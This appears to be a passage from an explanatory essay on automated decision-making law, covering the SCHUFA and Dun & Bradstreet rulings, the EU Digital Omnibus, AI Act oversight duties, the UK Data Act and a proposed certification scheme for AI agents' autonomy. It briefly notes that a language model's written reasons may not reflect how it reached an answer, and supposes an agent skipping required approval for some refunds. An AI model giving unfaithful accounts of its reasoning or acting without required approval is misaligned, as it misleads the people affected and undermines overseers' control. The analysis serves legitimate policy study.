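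The ruling still allows an agency in SCHUFA's position to calculate credit scores, but only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a German law on scoring could provide one. It doubted that this law was compatible with Article 22, because the law regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The Court of Justice left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the law was compatible.

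### How strong is "strongly"?

The judgment gives no percentage. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders treat the scores. Whether an agency is making decisions therefore depends on how its customers use its scores, which the agency may not know.

The Court judged reliance on a score by how often a low score leads to a refusal. This rate can be much higher than the share of all decisions that match the scores. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and 100 of them have scores below its usual limit. The bank refuses 98 of these, or 98 per cent. It also refuses 300 of the other 900, mostly because their incomes are too low, so its decisions match the scores in only 698 of the 1,000 cases.

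Even if loan officers refuse 98 of 100 low-scoring applicants, they may not be relying on the score. If the score is accurate, officers who study every file might reach the same decisions without it. The bank could test this by giving the 100 files to other officers with the scores removed. If those officers refused only 60, the score would probably account for about 38 of the refusals.

The same reasoning could apply to a language model that marks a disability claim as "not supported", if staff follow the model in almost every case. It is less certain to apply when one company both runs the model and refuses the claim. The Court's argument about a gap in protection concerned three parties, whereas a claimant can ask a single insurer to explain both the model's output and the refusal. But the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on how many companies are involved, so a court could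 still extend the ruling to the insurer.

### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered how much information this requires. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because her credit standing was too weak according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

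Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The company supplied nothing more, but the Vienna city authorities responsible for enforcing the ruling considered its duty fulfilled. CK went back to court. Strangely, the information she had received by then suggested that her credit standing was very good.

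An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the formula and the value it had assigned to each factor. He also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let the person understand which of their data the company used, even if the system is complex. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

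A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

A short, clear explanation is more useful to most people than a formula, but it is harder to verify. It can be false, as CK's experience suggests, and she could hardly have shown this without knowing the outcome of the real assessment. The expert's list of scores would have provided a check. Under the ruling, an authority or court can still carry out that check, but only if someone brings the case to it.

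### Explaining a rule, a score and a reading

When a decision follows a written rule, the explanation can be short and complete. The woman in the earlier example would have seen the mistake at once if her Robodebt notice had stated that her employer had reported A$26,000 for the year and that the department had assumed she earned A$1,000 every fortnight.

Explaining a refusal based on a statistical score requires choosing which factors to cite. Suppose an agency starts everyone at 560 points, deducts 50 for a missed payment and 30 for each change of address in the past three years, and a bank requires 500 for a loan. An applicant with one missed payment and two moves scores 450 and is refused. She would have got the loan without the missed payment (500 points) or without the two moves (510), but with one move fewer she would still have been refused (480).

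If the missed payment is an error, she can have it corrected. If she moved because her landlord sold the house, she can argue that her moves had nothing to do with her finances. But an agency that mentioned only the missed payment would be truthful and still omit the factor she might most want to dispute. She also isn't told why moving should lower her score by 30 points. With a model that has hundreds of interacting factors, the agency can choose from many more explanations that are true but incomplete.

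The Court requires a company to explain the principles it actually applied. When a language model reads a letter, the obvious explanation to offer is the reason the model writes for its answer. That reason may not meet the requirement because, as the NEH grants showed, it may not describe how the model reached the answer.

An insurer could instead vary the letter. Suppose a disability claimant writes, "On good days I can manage the stairs," and the model recommends refusal. The insurer runs the original letter 20 times and gets 18 refusals, then removes the sentence about the stairs and gets three refusals in another 20 runs. This is fairly good evidence that the sentence mattered. Testing each sentence of a 30-sentence letter takes 600 runs, which is practical. Testing every pair, in case two sentences matter only together, takes another 8,700. An honest explanation would also have to mention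 that the model did not recommend refusal in two of the 20 runs of the original letter.

It would be easier to have the model extract facts and let a written rule decide. The insurer could then tell the claimant that it took the letter to mean she can climb stairs, and cite the rule that led to the refusal. She could reply that she can do so only on good days. Nobody could tell her why the model overlooked those words, but she could correct the mistake without knowing. This works only if the insurer can write the criterion as a rule. Neither judgment involved a language model, so the courts have yet to decide what they would accept.

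### Changes in Brussels and London

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, companies could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The article would also list the circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, rather than begin with a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objects that this moves away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions".

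National governments appear to have resisted the change to the structure of Article 22. An early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, seemed to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026. In late November, talks were still waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its own position, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The existing article applies until the two institutions agree on a text.

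The EU's AI Act adds a separate duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

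The oversight duty applies even if a person makes the final decision, so it can cover cases that Article 22 does not. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and knowing about automation bias did not prevent trained doctors from accepting faulty advice.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them in a separate part of the omnibus, which it adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

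The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows software to make significant decisions alone in most cases. Organisations must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. The stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

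Under the British Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful. (The American judge in the grants case used a similar phrase when she found no "meaningful review" of ChatGPT's reasons.)

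A reviewer who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim would probably fail the British test, but the consequences would be milder than in the EU. For a decision that uses only ordinary data, a British organisation has to provide the safeguards, whereas a company in the EU must also qualify for an exception before it may automate the decision.

### The case for looser rules and the case against

According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), supporters of the EU package expect it to save €5 billion by 2029. That figure also covers changes to cookie rules and other laws, so little can be inferred from it about Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators' "maximalist readings" of data law made reform necessary.

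The contract exception shows why businesses want more clarity. A clerk could almost always make a lending decision, though more slowly, so on a strict reading automation is rarely "necessary". A lender would then have to rely on consent, which an applicant who needs the money can hardly refuse, or pay an employee to sign decisions without reading them. Reviewers often defer to machines, so a rule that leads to more signatures may cost money without catching many errors. Customers can also benefit from automation, for example when an insurer pays a vet's bill the same day.

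However, *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, a business model built on automation would justify itself. A lender could promise an answer within 60 seconds and then point out that no person can work that fast. People could still contest the decision afterwards, but that protects only those who know they can and have the time.

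Other laws rely on the GDPR, including a directive that gives people who work through online platforms a right to human review of certain automated decisions. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, expects that weaker GDPR rights would leave this directive in place but take away information that workers need to prove their case.

The argument about speed is strongest for approvals, and the argument about contesting decisions mostly concerns refusals. A law could let software approve applications alone but require a proper human review before a refusal, as California does for medical claims. Neither Article 22 nor the British Act makes this distinction. This rule would not suit every decision, because automatically approving a loan that someone cannot repay also does harm.

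### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify an agent before anyone uses it. The certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may run, on their five-level scale from the user as operator to the user as observer. The certifier could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

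The developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent will not exceed a given level of autonomy. The certifier would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to apply again, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for small updates.

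Suppose a shop wants a level 4 certificate for an agent that must ask before making any refund above £100. Even if the agent asks in all 300 test cases, it may fail to ask in up to about 1 per cent of real ones, by the same calculation as for customer-service agents. A shop with 10,000 such refunds a month might make up to about 100 of them without approval. The certifier would learn more by checking whether the payment tool blocks unapproved refunds above £100.

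The amount of testing is another difficulty. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for grading autonomy takes five rounds to place an agent at level 1. Starting at the level the developer expects would save some of this work. But companies often revise their prompts, and even a one-sentence change can alter an agent's decisions, so it is hard to tell which updates are small enough for the faster procedure. Certifiers may also be reluctant to fail an agent if its developer pays for the tests.

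The certificate would describe the agent, while Article 22 applies to decisions about people. Two banks could use the same level 4 agent, but staff at one might read each file while staff at the other approve everything. Feng and colleagues themselves note that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none.

SCHUFA's scoring software shows that a system with little autonomy can have great influence. It only returns a number for a lender to use, so it would belong near the bottom of the autonomy scale. The Court nevertheless treated that number as the decision because of how the banks used it. A regulator applying Article 22 would therefore need to know how often staff depart from a system's output, which can't be learned by testing the system alone.
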